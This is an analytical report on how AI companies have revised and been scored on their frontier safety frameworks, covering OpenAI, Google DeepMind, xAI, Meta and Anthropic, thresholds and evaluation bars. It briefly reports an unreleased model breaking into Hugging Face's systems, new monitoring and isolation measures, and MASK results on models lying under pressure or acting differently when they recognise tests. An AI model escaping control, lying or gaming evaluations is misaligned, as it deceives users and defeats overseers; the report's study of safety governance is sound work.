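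In *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, Zach Stein-Perlman objects that the new text doesn't say how sure OpenAI must be that its safeguards work, so it "isn't much of a commitment". But he finds the structure more sensible than before and the treatment of misaligned models much better.

OpenAI loosened its framework more clearly by removing persuasion. The first framework reserved its critical level for content "strong enough to convince almost anyone to take action on a belief" against their interests. OpenAI said that persuasion didn't fit its definition of severe harm, and that it would restrict political campaigning through its terms of service and watch for abuse after release. Zvi Mowshowitz rejects this argument in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*. A safety researcher who spoke anonymously to Goldman and Kahn found it reasonable, partly because persuasion is hard to test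 before release.

Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology worried that companies might drop risks from their frameworks just as their models were "inching up" on them. OpenAI had rated GPT-4o's persuasion risk as medium, the highest level at which it could release a model, so persuasion was among the categories most likely to hold up a later release. This gave OpenAI a possible motive to drop it, though persuasion was also hard to test.

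Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, criticised OpenAI for no longer requiring tests on fine-tuned models, which have had further training for a particular use. Such training can add dangerous abilities, so a developer that tests only the original model may miss them. Adler accused OpenAI of "quietly reducing its safety commitments", but said he was happy overall that it had updated the framework.

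A less noticed change is the loss of OpenAI's commitment to look for new categories of risk. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, point out that OpenAI's first framework promised a "dedicated workstream" for this and admitted that its list of risks was "almost certainly not exhaustive". They found almost no such commitment in any current framework. Version 2 of OpenAI's framework does add research on some newer dangers, such as models that copy themselves or undermine safeguards, but these research categories have no fixed thresholds.

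OpenAI released its o3 and o4-mini models the day after it published version 2. GPT-4.1 came out the same week without a safety report, because OpenAI did not consider it a frontier model. The revision followed reports that OpenAI had greatly shortened its safety reviews, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*.

However, OpenAI (2025) had announced in February that it would revise its thresholds later that year. It also judged that o3 and o4-mini did not reach the High level in any tracked category, so it didn't need the new rule for High models to release them. The advance notice makes it less likely that OpenAI changed its framework at the last minute to allow the release. But OpenAI did not say in advance what the changes would be, so outsiders couldn't object to particular ones before they took effect.

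### OpenAI's clause about rivals

The clause about rivals applies if another frontier developer "releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards". In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI set four conditions for any adjustment. It would first confirm that the risk landscape had changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, and judge that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also keep its safeguards at "a level more protective", presumably than the rival's.

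The last condition could permit a large reduction. If OpenAI's safeguards stopped 99 of every 100 dangerous requests and the rival's stopped 50, OpenAI could reduce its rate to 60 and still be more protective. The condition about overall risk is stricter, but how much it limits OpenAI depends on the rival's model. If attackers can get the same help from that model, OpenAI can argue that its extra safeguards prevent little harm, though this argument is much weaker if OpenAI's model is more capable or easier to use.

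Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, said of the revision that "the race to the bottom is speeding up". The critic Gary Marcus thought the clause showed that competitive pressure governed OpenAI's decisions. A defender of the clause could cite Anthropic's argument that careful developers would otherwise fall behind careless ones.

OpenAI's promise to acknowledge an adjustment makes use of the clause easier to monitor than a private decision to relax would be. OpenAI's public case for releasing its Astra model in September 2026 relied on its own safeguards, not on this clause. On 30 November, in *People must remain in control of the future*, the company proposed shared safety standards for AI. If rivals adopted such standards, OpenAI would have fewer occasions to use the clause.

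### The rewrite announced in August 2026

On 18 August 2026, OpenAI said it would "evolve" its Preparedness Framework. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) described this as a rewrite of a document that mostly dated from 2023. OpenAI was responding to a test in which one of its unreleased models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and to its own conclusion that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level for cyberattacks.

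OpenAI doesn't seem to have published the new text by late November. Its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), a safety report from 17 November, still uses the Tracked Categories and the High and Critical levels of version 2, so it is too early to say whether the rewrite will loosen or tighten the thresholds.

OpenAI announced stricter measures in the meantime. According to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI's monitoring previously concentrated on models in internal use and on its largest training runs. It now covers all reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) and all evaluations in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools. If staff can't establish within 30 minutes that a top-priority alert is false, they are expected to stop the activity. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring adds about 20% to the computing power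 needed to run the monitored models. OpenAI also requires stronger isolation from the internet for risky work.

OpenAI adopted these measures in response to a failure. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI was not monitoring the model that escaped, because it had underestimated what the model could do. The tightening is therefore weak evidence of how strict OpenAI would have been without the incident. But it had substantial drawbacks for OpenAI, which adopted it before releasing a major model, when a company looking for an easier target would have wanted looser rules.

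OpenAI also kept the old threshold while planning to replace its framework. A model is Critical under version 2 if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws "in many hardened real-world critical systems without human intervention". OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) announced on 1 September that Astra met this definition. The company had delayed parts of Astra's development and could have avoided the label by rewriting the definition first.

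Version 2 had not, however, specified what safeguards a Critical model would need. OpenAI had to decide this while preparing Astra for release, and then judged its own safeguards sufficient. Anthropic had also put off specifying the safeguards for its higher levels.

### OpenAI's second framework

In May 2026, OpenAI published a separate *Frontier Governance Framework* for California's law and the European Union's code of practice. This is now the company's official framework under the Californian law, while its Preparedness Framework continues to describe practices that may go further. The two documents can be used to compare a legally enforceable promise with a voluntary one from the same company. If penalties lead companies to choose softer targets, the Frontier Governance Framework should be easier to satisfy than the Preparedness Framework.

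The legal document's thresholds are no softer. Its highest tier for cyberattacks describes the same abilities as the Critical level, and its middle tier for biology keeps the comparison with tools from 2021. But the consequences of reaching a tier are vaguer. The document doesn't assign particular safeguards to each tier, and OpenAI promises only to tailor its measures to the model and its use. It also omits the clause about rivals.

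The legal document is stricter in other respects. It restores manipulation as a category of risk, although OpenAI calls its approach there "exploratory" and still prefers monitoring after release to testing beforehand. It also requires OpenAI to publish a changelog, with reasons, within 30 days of a material update, which will give outsiders a better record of changes to the legal text. The law seems to have weakened some promises and strengthened others.

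### Google DeepMind

Google DeepMind replaced version 2.0 of its Frontier Safety Framework with version 3.0 in September 2025. Stelling and colleagues compared the two and found several places where the wording had become less specific.

| Subject | Version 2.0 | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Updating the argument that a model is safe | "will be updated" | "may be updated if deemed necessary" |
| AI that speeds up AI research | "substantially accelerating (e.g. 2x) from 2020–2024 rates" | "substantially accelerating from historical rates" |
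| Weapons | Mentions "dual-use scientific protocols" and a "self-replicating CBRN agent" | "uplift in reference scenarios" |
| Cyberattacks | Two thresholds with numerical benchmarks | One shared definition |
| Monitoring after release | Four sources of evidence | "post-market monitoring" |
| Oversight | Three named councils | "appropriate governance function" |
| Competitors | No provision | Extra risk relative to competitors can help justify a release |

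The new research threshold could become harder to reach over time. Suppose the speed of AI research was 1 in 2020–2024, has since risen to 1.8, and would reach 2.2 with a new model. The model would cross the threshold under version 2.0, because 2.2 is more than double the 2020–2024 speed. Under version 3.0, Google DeepMind could compare 2.2 with the current 1.8 and conclude that an increase of 22% was not substantial. It could also apply the new wording more strictly than the old, by treating a rise from 1 to 1.5 as substantial. Outsiders can't tell which reading the company will choose.

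Other changes mainly make the framework harder to check. Google DeepMind may still use the same councils and the same evidence after release, but if it stops, outsiders can no longer show that it broke a promise.

Version 3.0 also tightened some parts of the framework. Google DeepMind added a threshold for harmful manipulation, five months after OpenAI had dropped persuasion. It paid more attention to models that might resist human control, and extended its safety reviews to large internal deployments of models that could speed up AI research. The company explained these additions when it announced the new version, but Stelling and colleagues found no change log or explanation for the losses in their comparison. Zhu found a similar pattern across the industry.

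Their comparison lists only changes that lowered a score, so it can't show whether version 3.0 was looser overall. They also caution that a company can simplify its public text while strengthening its internal practice.

### xAI

xAI published a draft framework in February 2025 and a revised one in August. Stelling and colleagues found that where the draft said what the company "would" do, the revision used "may" throughout. The draft committed xAI to having outside experts test its safeguards. In August, the company said only that it "may" give "vetted and qualified" outside testers or government agencies unredacted versions of its publications. Reading a report is a much weaker check than trying to break the safeguards.

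xAI's promise about emergencies changed in the same way. In February, xAI committed to notifying law enforcement "immediately" in certain cases, but in August it wrote "we may notify". An observer could have shown that xAI broke the first promise by finding an incident it had not reported, whereas the second is almost impossible to break. The August version covers the same subject but removes most of the target, which gives xAI more slack.

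The August text has strengths. It protects employees who report breaches, including those who warn government agencies about imminent threats to public safety, and it is unusual in describing the access that outside reviewers might receive. Because the February text was a draft, xAI can reasonably say that it had not finished deciding what to promise, but it did not explain the weaker wording or publish a change log.

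Lawyers may have influenced the change from "would" to "may", since a company that can be fined for breaking its commitments has more reason to avoid firm verbs. The EU's obligations for developers of general-purpose models began to apply on 2 August 2025, less than three weeks before the revision, and California was considering a law that would penalize companies for breaking their own frameworks. Google DeepMind published version 3.0 a week before California's governor signed that law. But ordinary editing could have produced the same wording, and neither company has said that the laws played a part.

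### Meta and thresholds that depend on competitors

Meta's threshold applies only if a model "would uniquely enable execution of a threat scenario". If a competitor has already released a model that enables the same attack, Meta's model doesn't enable it uniquely. The threshold can therefore rise whenever another developer releases a more dangerous model, even if Meta's framework stays the same. A history of the framework's revisions would not show this loosening, or a switch to less demanding tests.

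To judge whether a model has crossed a threshold like Meta's, an outsider needs to know which competing models the company compared it with and what those models could do.

The frameworks of Google DeepMind and OpenAI depend on competitors in different ways. Google DeepMind compares some dangerous abilities with those of "widely available" models, so its baseline can also change without a decision by the company. OpenAI must decide to adjust its requirements and announce the decision. OpenAI's approach is the easiest of the three to observe, but critics directed most of their anger at it, perhaps because the company stated so plainly that it might adjust its requirements.

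Stelling and colleagues warn that such rules could weaken standards collectively, since each developer's lower standard becomes part of the baseline for the others. For example, if a careless developer released a model that helps with cyberattacks, a second could release a similar model on the grounds that it adds little risk, and a third could point to both. Each might be right about its own small contribution, but attackers would have more models to choose from and more chances to find one with weak safeguards. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, argues, by contrast, that fixed thresholds could put careful companies at a disadvantage if competitors go ahead with weaker safeguards.

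### Whether loosening clusters before releases

The dates below use the nearest major model, whether it came before or after the revision.

| Revision | Published reasons | Change log | Nearest major release |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 15 April 2025 | Yes | Yes | o3, 1 day later |
| xAI, 20 August 2025 | None for the weaker wording | No | Grok 4, 42 days earlier |
| Google DeepMind, 22 September 2025 | For additions, not for the losses | No | Gemini 3 Pro, 57 days later |
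| OpenAI, rewrite announced 18 August 2026 | Yes, for the plan | No new text yet | Astra, 16 days later |

Of the three completed revisions, only the first, OpenAI's in April 2025, came in the fortnight before a major release. If a company releases a major model every 60 days, a random date has about a 23% chance of falling in such a fortnight, and at least one of three random dates would do so about 55% of the time. OpenAI's timing is therefore unremarkable on its own. Two of Anthropic's four revisions from October 2024 to February 2026 also came in the fortnight before a major release, bringing the total to three out of seven. Chance alone would produce at least that many about 21% of the time.

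The answer also depends on what counts as a release. Google released an updated Gemini 2.5 Flash three days after version 3.0 of its framework, and xAI released a coding model eight days after its own revision. If these smaller models count, all three revisions came in the two weeks before a release. But counting them also makes releases much more frequent. If releases come every 20 days, a random date has a 70% chance of falling in the two weeks before a release, and three random dates would all do so about a third of the time.

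Most of these revisions also tightened some rules, so the stricter and looser changes have the same date. OpenAI's announcement of August 2026 came shortly before a release and mainly described stricter measures. A stronger test would compare the dates on which companies loosened and tightened individual rules across many revisions, and check whether each loosening removed a rule that the next model would have triggered.

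Even a simple test of timing would need more cases. If companies made half of their loosening revisions in the two weeks before a major release, instead of the 23% expected by chance, a researcher would need about 22 loosening revisions to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

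## Independent scores of the frameworks and of compliance

Comparing two versions of a framework shows whether it became stricter or looser, but not how strict either version is. Some researchers have tried to measure strictness by scoring every company's text against the same criteria. Others have scored whether companies did what they promised. A company can score low on the first measure and high on the second, because it is easier to keep promises that require little.

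### How an easy promise improves a compliance score

Suppose experts agree that a careful developer would test its models for dangerous abilities twelve times a year. Company A promises two rounds of tests and completes both. Company B promises twelve and completes nine.

| | Tests promised | Tests done | Promise compared with the standard | Share of promise kept | Tests done compared with the standard |
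|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company A | 2 | 2 | 17% | 100% | 17% |
| Company B | 12 | 9 | 100% | 75% | 75% |
| Company B after cutting its promise | 9 | 9 | 75% | 100% | 75% |

Company A has a perfect compliance record, although B tests its models more than four times as often. If B lowered its promise to nine tests, its compliance would rise to 100% without any extra testing. Scoring only the text of a promise ignores what the company does, so B's original promise would earn full marks even if B never ran a test. The measure in the last column avoids both problems, but it requires an agreed standard and evidence of what each company did.

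Signatories to the commitments made at the Seoul summit promised to publish a safety framework. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) reports that eight of the twenty signatories had not published one. The other twelve kept the promise, regardless of how much their frameworks contained.

### How much the frameworks promise

Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored those twelve frameworks in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*. The researchers worked at SaferAI, a nonprofit, and took their 65 criteria from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria cover four equally weighted areas: identifying risks, analysing them, reducing them, and governance. A framework scores 0% on a criterion it doesn't mention, 50% if it covers the subject moderately well and 100% if its treatment is exemplary. Commitments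 worded as "we may" score lower than those worded as "we will".

In the study's latest revision, scores range from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with OpenAI at 33% and a median of 18%. A company that matched the best of the twelve companies on each criterion would score 54%, so stronger written commitments are possible.

Analysing risks was the weakest area, with a median of 17% and a best possible combination of only 39%. All twelve companies scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept. None scored above 10% on numerical targets for safeguards against misuse, such as a limit on how often jailbreaks succeed. Other low scores were just as widespread:

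- Nine companies scored 0% on looking for previously unknown kinds of risk, and the other three scored at most 10%.
- The median score was 6% for measures against losing control of a model.
- Seven companies scored 0% on internal audits.
- All twelve scored 0% on promising not to interfere with outside evaluators' findings.

Several of these gaps make it hard to prove that a company has broken a commitment. An outsider can check a promise to keep successful jailbreaks below 1%, but not a promise to reduce risk to an acceptable level. The gaps may exist because nobody yet knows how to measure some of these risks well. That explanation is weaker for governance, where the best combination reaches 75% and the median is 20%, and because other industries have had risk committees and internal auditors for decades.

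A high score doesn't necessarily mean that a framework is demanding. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that a company could score well for defining a threshold even if it is too high to catch a dangerous model in time. For testing frequency, for example, Anthropic received 100% because it specified an interval in both time and computing power. Naver received 90% for promising tests every three months, or whenever performance increased sixfold. Anthropic's interval was by then six months, so it scored higher despite promising to test half as often. The study mainly measures how specific and complete the promises are, which makes lenient promises easier to detect but doesn't show how lenient they are.

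Companies outside the leading five developers (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta) scored highest on 16 of the 65 criteria. G42, for example, scored 90% for promising annual external audits and came third overall. One possible reason is that such companies face less pressure to act on what they write, so they can more easily publish ambitious text. SaferAI had also helped write G42's framework, as the researchers disclose.

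The study gives credit for promises without checking whether companies kept them. xAI scored 75% for committing to tell the public about its risk assessments, but in July 2025 it had released Grok 4 without a model card, the document in which developers usually report safety tests. Grok 4 also exceeded cyberattack thresholds in xAI's draft framework, and xAI left them out of the final version, published the following month. This is consistent with a company lowering a target after missing it, although xAI had never adopted the draft as its final policy.

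### Compliance with the White House commitments

The most detailed study of compliance is *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025), which covers eight commitments. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI agreed to them in July 2023. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple joined in July 2024. The researchers split the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and looked for evidence in what each company had published by the end of 2024.

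| Commitment | Average score |
|---|---|
| Mark AI-generated sound and images so that people can identify them | 92% |
| Report publicly on what models can do, their limits and their risks | 64% |
| Research risks to society, such as discrimination and loss of privacy | 55% |
| Share information about risks with companies and governments | 53% |
| Have experts attack models to find weaknesses (red-teaming) | 35% |
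| Help address society's greatest challenges | 35% |
| Reward outsiders who report flaws | 34% |
| Protect model weights | 23% |

The study's summary gives 17% for protecting weights. The two figures seem to differ because Palantir gets full marks only in the detailed results. On either figure, this commitment had the least evidence of fulfilment.

OpenAI scored highest overall, with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80%. Apple came last with 13%, though it had signed a year later than most. The average was 53%. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, took the top six places, all with scores above 66%.

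All the signatories accepted essentially the same commitments, so no company could improve its score by writing an easier version. But some commitments were easy for particular companies. Many companies received full credit on the commitment to mark AI-generated sound and images because they made no models that produce either. The eight companies that did make such models averaged 84%, still higher than the average for any other commitment.

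Other indicators required little beyond what companies were already likely to do. All 16 reported what their models could do, which Wang and colleagues note the market encourages anyway. All 16 also met the requirement to join a safety forum, because they belonged to the same government consortium. The July 2023 signatories averaged 69% and the September group 45%, although both had more than 15 months to act. The researchers suspect that the commitments fitted the first group's existing business better. If so, some of the higher scores reflect how little those companies had to change, much as many pledges under England's Responsibility Deal described work already under way.

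The original text applied only to models "more powerful than the current industry frontier", which then included GPT-4 and Claude 2. A company that signed in July but hadn't built a stronger model could argue that the commitments didn't yet apply to it. The September version instead covered models more powerful than the company's own best one. Wang and colleagues scored each company on its leading model at the end of 2024.

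Some companies graded themselves more generously than the researchers did. Meta said it had met the commitment to share information by publishing material about its models, but the researchers gave credit only for sharing beyond what was public. Salesforce cited its rewards for people who report security flaws but did not specify that the programme covered its AI systems. The commitments were so vague that neither company had clearly violated them.

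### The Future of Life Institute's index

The Future of Life Institute grades companies on a mixture of promises and conduct. For its July 2026 edition, seven reviewers assessed nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas, using evidence up to 3 June. One area covers the text of safety frameworks, and another covers the tests companies carried out. Reviewers grade against absolute standards, so a company can't raise its grade simply by keeping an easy promise.

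Anthropic received a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a C, Meta a D+, and Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud a D−. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. The overall scores, on a scale from 0 to 4.3, hardly reflect the institute's finding that four leading companies had weakened or voided their pledges to pause.

| Edition | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | 2.64 | 2.10 | 1.76 |
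| December 2025 | 2.67 | 2.31 | 2.08 |
| July 2026 | 2.66 | 2.28 | 2.01 |

Anthropic's grade for its safety framework even rose, from a C+ in the Future of Life Institute's December edition to a B− in July, after the company dropped its commitment to pause. One reviewer thought this retreat "undermined safety frameworks across the board", but the reviewers also credited the framework's detailed definitions and its provisions for outside review. A company can therefore loosen its most demanding promise and still get a better grade if it adds enough elsewhere. Checking whether targets have become easier requires following individual promises, as Zhu did, because the total score can rise even when some of them are weakened.

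The index comes closest to separating ambition from compliance in how it assesses whistleblowing. It has separate indicators for how openly a company publishes its policy, how good the policy is and how the company has treated people who raise concerns. Reviewers considered Meta's policy reasonable in quality but marked Meta down for enforcing an agreement that stopped someone from criticising the company.

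Mistral objected to the index in Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*. It said the approach penalises companies that publish their models' weights, whose customers can add the safety controls they need. This argument has some force for safeguards that customers can install themselves, but it doesn't explain why Mistral lacks the safety framework it promised in Seoul. The article contains no reply from the four companies that had weakened their pledges, though Anthropic and OpenAI had already published reasons for their revisions.

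Axios also noted that the Future of Life Institute has long campaigned on catastrophic risks from AI and that several reviewers share its concerns. One of them, the computer scientist Stuart Russell, said in a statement published by the institute that companies now plan to release systems "even if it's demonstrably unsafe to do so". Some indicators also reflect the institute's priorities. Companies get credit for answering its survey and for endorsing a call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe, so a company could lose marks on both even if it kept all its promises.

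### Public evidence, judgement and weights

Nine companies appear in at least two of the three studies.

| Company | Framework text (Stelling and colleagues) | White House commitments (Wang and colleagues) | Overall grade, July 2026 (Future of Life Institute) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 80% | C+ |
| OpenAI | 33% | 83% | C |
| Meta | 21% | 67% | D+ |
| Google or Google DeepMind | 20% | 77% | C |
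| Microsoft | 18% | 73% | – |
| Amazon | 18% | 67% | – |
| NVIDIA | 16% | 50% | – |
| xAI | 16% | – | F |
| Cohere | 8% | 43% | – |

The two rankings are similar for the eight companies with both percentages, with a correlation of about 0.86 (1 would mean identical rankings). Companies with fuller frameworks also tended to have more evidence of keeping their promises to the White House. This doesn't show that companies with demanding frameworks keep the promises in them, because the White House commitments were separate promises. None of the three studies calculates how fully each company has fulfilled its own framework.

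The rankings may also agree because companies that publish a lot score higher in both studies. Only one of the eight White House commitments required public reporting, so a company could have kept the others without leaving evidence that Wang and colleagues could count. This matters most for protecting model weights, because publishing details of the safeguards could help thieves. However, each security indicator was met by at least one company, so some disclosure is possible. The Future of Life Institute likewise can't verify companies' claims and has to assume their official reports are truthful.

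Small differences between companies' scores are unreliable because the scores depend on graders' judgement. Two members of Wang's team scored every company independently and initially agreed on 76% of the 480 decisions. Companies met about half of the indicators, so two people guessing at random, each marking about half as met, would have agreed about 50% of the time. The two graders disagreed on about seven indicators per company, which the whole team then settled by discussion. OpenAI finished only one indicator ahead of Anthropic, so their order means little, but the gap of 21 indicators between OpenAI and Apple is too large for such disagreements to explain. Stelling and colleagues publish their reasons for all 780 scores, so readers can challenge them. The Future of Life Institute keeps its reviewers' individual grades confidential.

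Weighting can also change how companies rank. Wang and colleagues weight each indicator equally, so public reporting, with seven indicators, counts three and a half times as much as rewards for reporting flaws, which has two. Google scores 77% and Microsoft 73%. If the eight commitments counted equally, Microsoft would lead by 74% to 72%. The Future of Life Institute gives its six areas equal weight but lets reviewers decide what matters most within each, so two reviewers could agree on all the facts about a framework and still grade it differently.

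The three studies also share some of their material. The Future of Life Institute uses SaferAI's indicators for safety frameworks and drew on SaferAI's evidence, though the institute's own reviewers chose the grades. When both organizations rate Anthropic's framework highest, their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they had investigated separately.

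## How demanding the tests behind the thresholds are

Scores for a framework's text don't capture how demanding the developer's tests are, because that depends partly on the evaluation bar, which developers usually set outside the framework.

### From words to a number

To turn a written threshold into a test, a developer chooses a task, the score that would cause concern, and how much effort to put into eliciting the model's capabilities, and then judges the result. Each of these steps can make the test less demanding.

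Suppose a company decides that a model is dangerous if it can answer at least 70 of 100 questions about laboratory work. Its new model would answer 75 with careful prompting and several attempts at each question, but the testers allow only one attempt, and it answers 68. Reviewers then discard five questions as ambiguous, all of which the model had answered correctly, so the final score is 63 out of 95, or 66%. The company reports that the model is below the threshold. Each decision may have been reasonable, and the model would still have exceeded a threshold of 60%. But no threshold will make the test informative if the questions have little to do with what stops novices from building weapons.

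A developer has more room to set an undemanding test if it chooses the test after seeing how the model performs. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) describes standard risk management, in which an organisation decides how much risk is acceptable at the planning stage, before it analyses any particular risk. Anthropic's first policy followed this order and specified tests in advance. In October 2024, Anthropic replaced those tests with a general duty to argue that a model is far enough from each threshold. It said that its most accurate tests changed too often for its board to approve them beforehand, and that fixed tests could miss new dangers or be too cautious.

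The same revision dropped a rule about using 1% of computing power for elicitation and instead required testers to match the effort expected of real attackers. The new requirement could demand more work, but an outsider can check a percentage more easily than a judgement about attackers.

### xAI's bar for dishonesty

xAI (2025) published one of the few numerical bars in its August framework. It would release a model only if the model lied in fewer than one in two scenarios on MASK, a public benchmark for honesty. MASK asks a model a question neutrally, to find out what it believes, and then puts it under pressure to say something else. For example, a model might correctly say that a company has recalled a medicine, but deny it when told to write as the company's press officer.

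The table compares several models' rates with the threshold. The first four rates come from the original MASK study, as reported by gentic.news. The others come from xAI's model cards, so the two sets may not be strictly comparable.

| Model | Share of scenarios in which it lied | Margin against the 50% bar |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 2 (xAI) | 63% | Fails by 13 points |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 53.5% | Fails by 3.5 points |
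| o3-mini (OpenAI) | 48.6% | Passes by 1.4 points |
| GPT-4o (OpenAI) | 44.5% | Passes by 5.5 points |
| Grok 4 (xAI, August 2025) | 43% | Passes by 7 points |
| Grok 4.1 with extended reasoning (xAI, November 2025) | 49% | Passes by 1 point |

The bar was high enough that xAI's own Grok 2 would have failed. But xAI published the framework together with the model card for Grok 4, so it almost certainly knew its best model would pass. The bar also left room for later models to get worse, and Grok 4.1 passed even though it lied more often than Grok 4.

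A one-point margin means little on a test of this size. MASK has 1,000 public scenarios, which gives a standard error of about 1.6 points. A model whose true lying rate is 51% would still have about a 26% chance of scoring below 50%. Grok 4.1's result is what one would expect if companies aim just inside their targets, but a single result could easily land there by chance.

A developer can also improve its score with little effort. *The MASK Benchmark* found that instructing models to "always be honest" improved honesty by about 12%, though they still lied in many cases. xAI gives its models a similar instruction. This helps protect people who use the product with the instruction in place, but business customers who write their own instructions may not get this protection.

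Some critics object more to the choice of test than to the threshold. *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* argues that MASK has almost nothing to do with catastrophic risk from misaligned models. xAI reasons that a model that tends to deceive could be harder to control, which is plausible. But its framework doesn't explain why lying in 49% of scenarios would be acceptable. xAI also acknowledges that a model may behave differently if it recognises a test, and MASK's scenarios are public, which could make them easier to recognise.

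The other numerical bar in xAI's framework looks much stricter. The company's models must answer fewer than one in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry on an internal test developed with the biosecurity organisation SecureBio. But the protection this gives depends on whether an attacker can keep trying. If a model answers a forbidden question 4% of the time and each rewording is an independent attempt, someone who tries 50 versions has about an 87% chance of getting an answer. Real attempts are not independent, and a company can ban a persistent user, but the bar doesn't specify how hard testers must try to get an answer.

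xAI also lists four benchmarks of dangerous knowledge and skills, covering virology, laboratory protocols and hacking among other subjects, without saying what score on any of them would stop a release. It planned to add more thresholds later.

### A trial of help with biological weapons

A trial with human participants is a more realistic test of the danger than a quiz. Anthropic described one in its *System Card: Claude Opus 4 & Claude Sonnet 4* (2025). Participants had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group could use only the internet, while the others could also use a Claude model without its safeguards. Graders scored the plans against a detailed list of the steps involved.

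Anthropic measured "uplift" by dividing the average score of a group with a model by the average score of a group without one. It judged that an uplift of five would add significant risk and that an uplift of up to 2.8 would keep the risk acceptable.

| Group | Average score | Uplift |
|---|---|---|
| Internet only | 25% ± 13 | – |
| With Claude Sonnet 4 | 42% ± 11 | 1.7 |
| With Claude Opus 4 | 63% ± 13 | 2.5 |

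The upper bar was impossible to reach in this trial, because the group without a model scored 25% and even perfect plans from the other groups would have given an uplift of only 4. Anthropic may not have foreseen this, since it couldn't know that group's score in advance, but it shows that a bar set as a ratio can be more lenient than it looks. The ratio also depends heavily on the comparison group. If better-prepared participants had scored 35% without a model, the same plans written with Claude Opus 4 would have given an uplift of only 1.8.

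The results were also imprecise. Based on the ranges in the table, the uplift from Claude Opus 4 could have been as low as 1.3 (50% against 38%) or as high as 6.3 (76% against 12%). Someone who writes a good plan may also be unable to carry it out, so the trial may have overstated the danger.

Claude Opus 4 was therefore below even the lower bar, but Anthropic decided it could not rule out that the model had crossed the CBRN-3 threshold and released it with ASL-3 safeguards. It released Claude Sonnet 4 with its ordinary safeguards. A company that wanted to avoid the ASL-3 safeguards could have cited the 2.8 figure as its justification. Anthropic had loosened the ASL-3 security standard eight days earlier, which made the decision less burdensome, but it still had to run the classifiers and other protections against misuse.

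### Anthropic's threshold for AI research

Anthropic also has a threshold for models that speed up AI research. The danger is that such models could help build better ones, which would speed up research further, until neither the company nor governments could keep up. Anthropic has revised this threshold's definition several times, according to its changelog.

| Version | What the threshold covers |
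|---|---|
| 2.0, October 2024 | Models that can "significantly advance AI development" |
| 2.1, March 2025 | Two levels: automating entry-level research, and dramatically speeding up the combined growth of computing power and better methods |
| 3.1, April 2026 | Revised measurement, to "better reflect our underlying intent" |
| 3.4, July 2026 | Models that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost, or a doubling of the pace of AI progress |

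The current policy no longer has a separate level for entry-level research. It says it may be sensible to add thresholds that are easier to reach or measure, with less demanding safeguards, but it doesn't yet contain any for AI research.

A doubling means that one year brings as much progress as two years would have brought before. If computing power and better methods normally make training nine times as effective each year, doubling the pace would make it 81 times as effective in a year. The pace must be double both the fastest pace that Anthropic sustained over at least three generations of models without much help from AI and the pace it would now expect without that help. It must also be plausible that automation explains much of the change, and likely that the trend will lead to further acceleration.

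The July revision settled a case that staff had been discussing, in which progress would have slowed to half its old pace because new ideas had become harder to find, but help from AI kept it at the old pace. AI would then have doubled the speed of progress, but outsiders would see no acceleration. Anthropic decided that this would not cross the threshold, because the slowdown from other causes might continue to cancel out the help from AI. The decision fits the stated purpose of detecting a runaway process. It also made the threshold harder to reach, and it came a week before 15 July, the date covered by the company's next assessment.

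#### The February and August assessments

Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report concluded that the risk of a catastrophe from automated research was very low. METR (2026) reviewed the argument and found that the evidence did not adequately support it. The Risk Report drew on a survey of Anthropic's staff about how they used the model. METR thought the survey was weak evidence about the overall risk, because the sample was small and the questions were too coarse and poorly framed. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a no. The argument did not account for the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before automating it completely.

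METR still agreed that the risk was very low, partly because its own tests showed that Claude Opus 4.6 could not automate research in key domains. So the conclusion was probably right, even though the published argument for it was weak. METR's *Updated Review* notes that the report also relied substantially on evidence Anthropic had not published, which made it harder for others to check.

By August, the result was much closer to the threshold. Anthropic said that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Benzinga (2026) reported that the company was less confident than before because its most concrete tests had begun to saturate, with models scoring too well for the tests to measure further improvement.

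Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, compares this with the private version that METR read, in which Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated that one of the report's indicators implied a factor of 1.97 and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

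The public statement accurately described the central estimate but left out how close that estimate was to two. If the true factor were normally distributed around 1.97 with a standard deviation of 0.3, it would have a 46% chance of exceeding two. Anthropic believed the estimate was too high, which would lower this chance, though probably not as far as readers would infer from "not yet".

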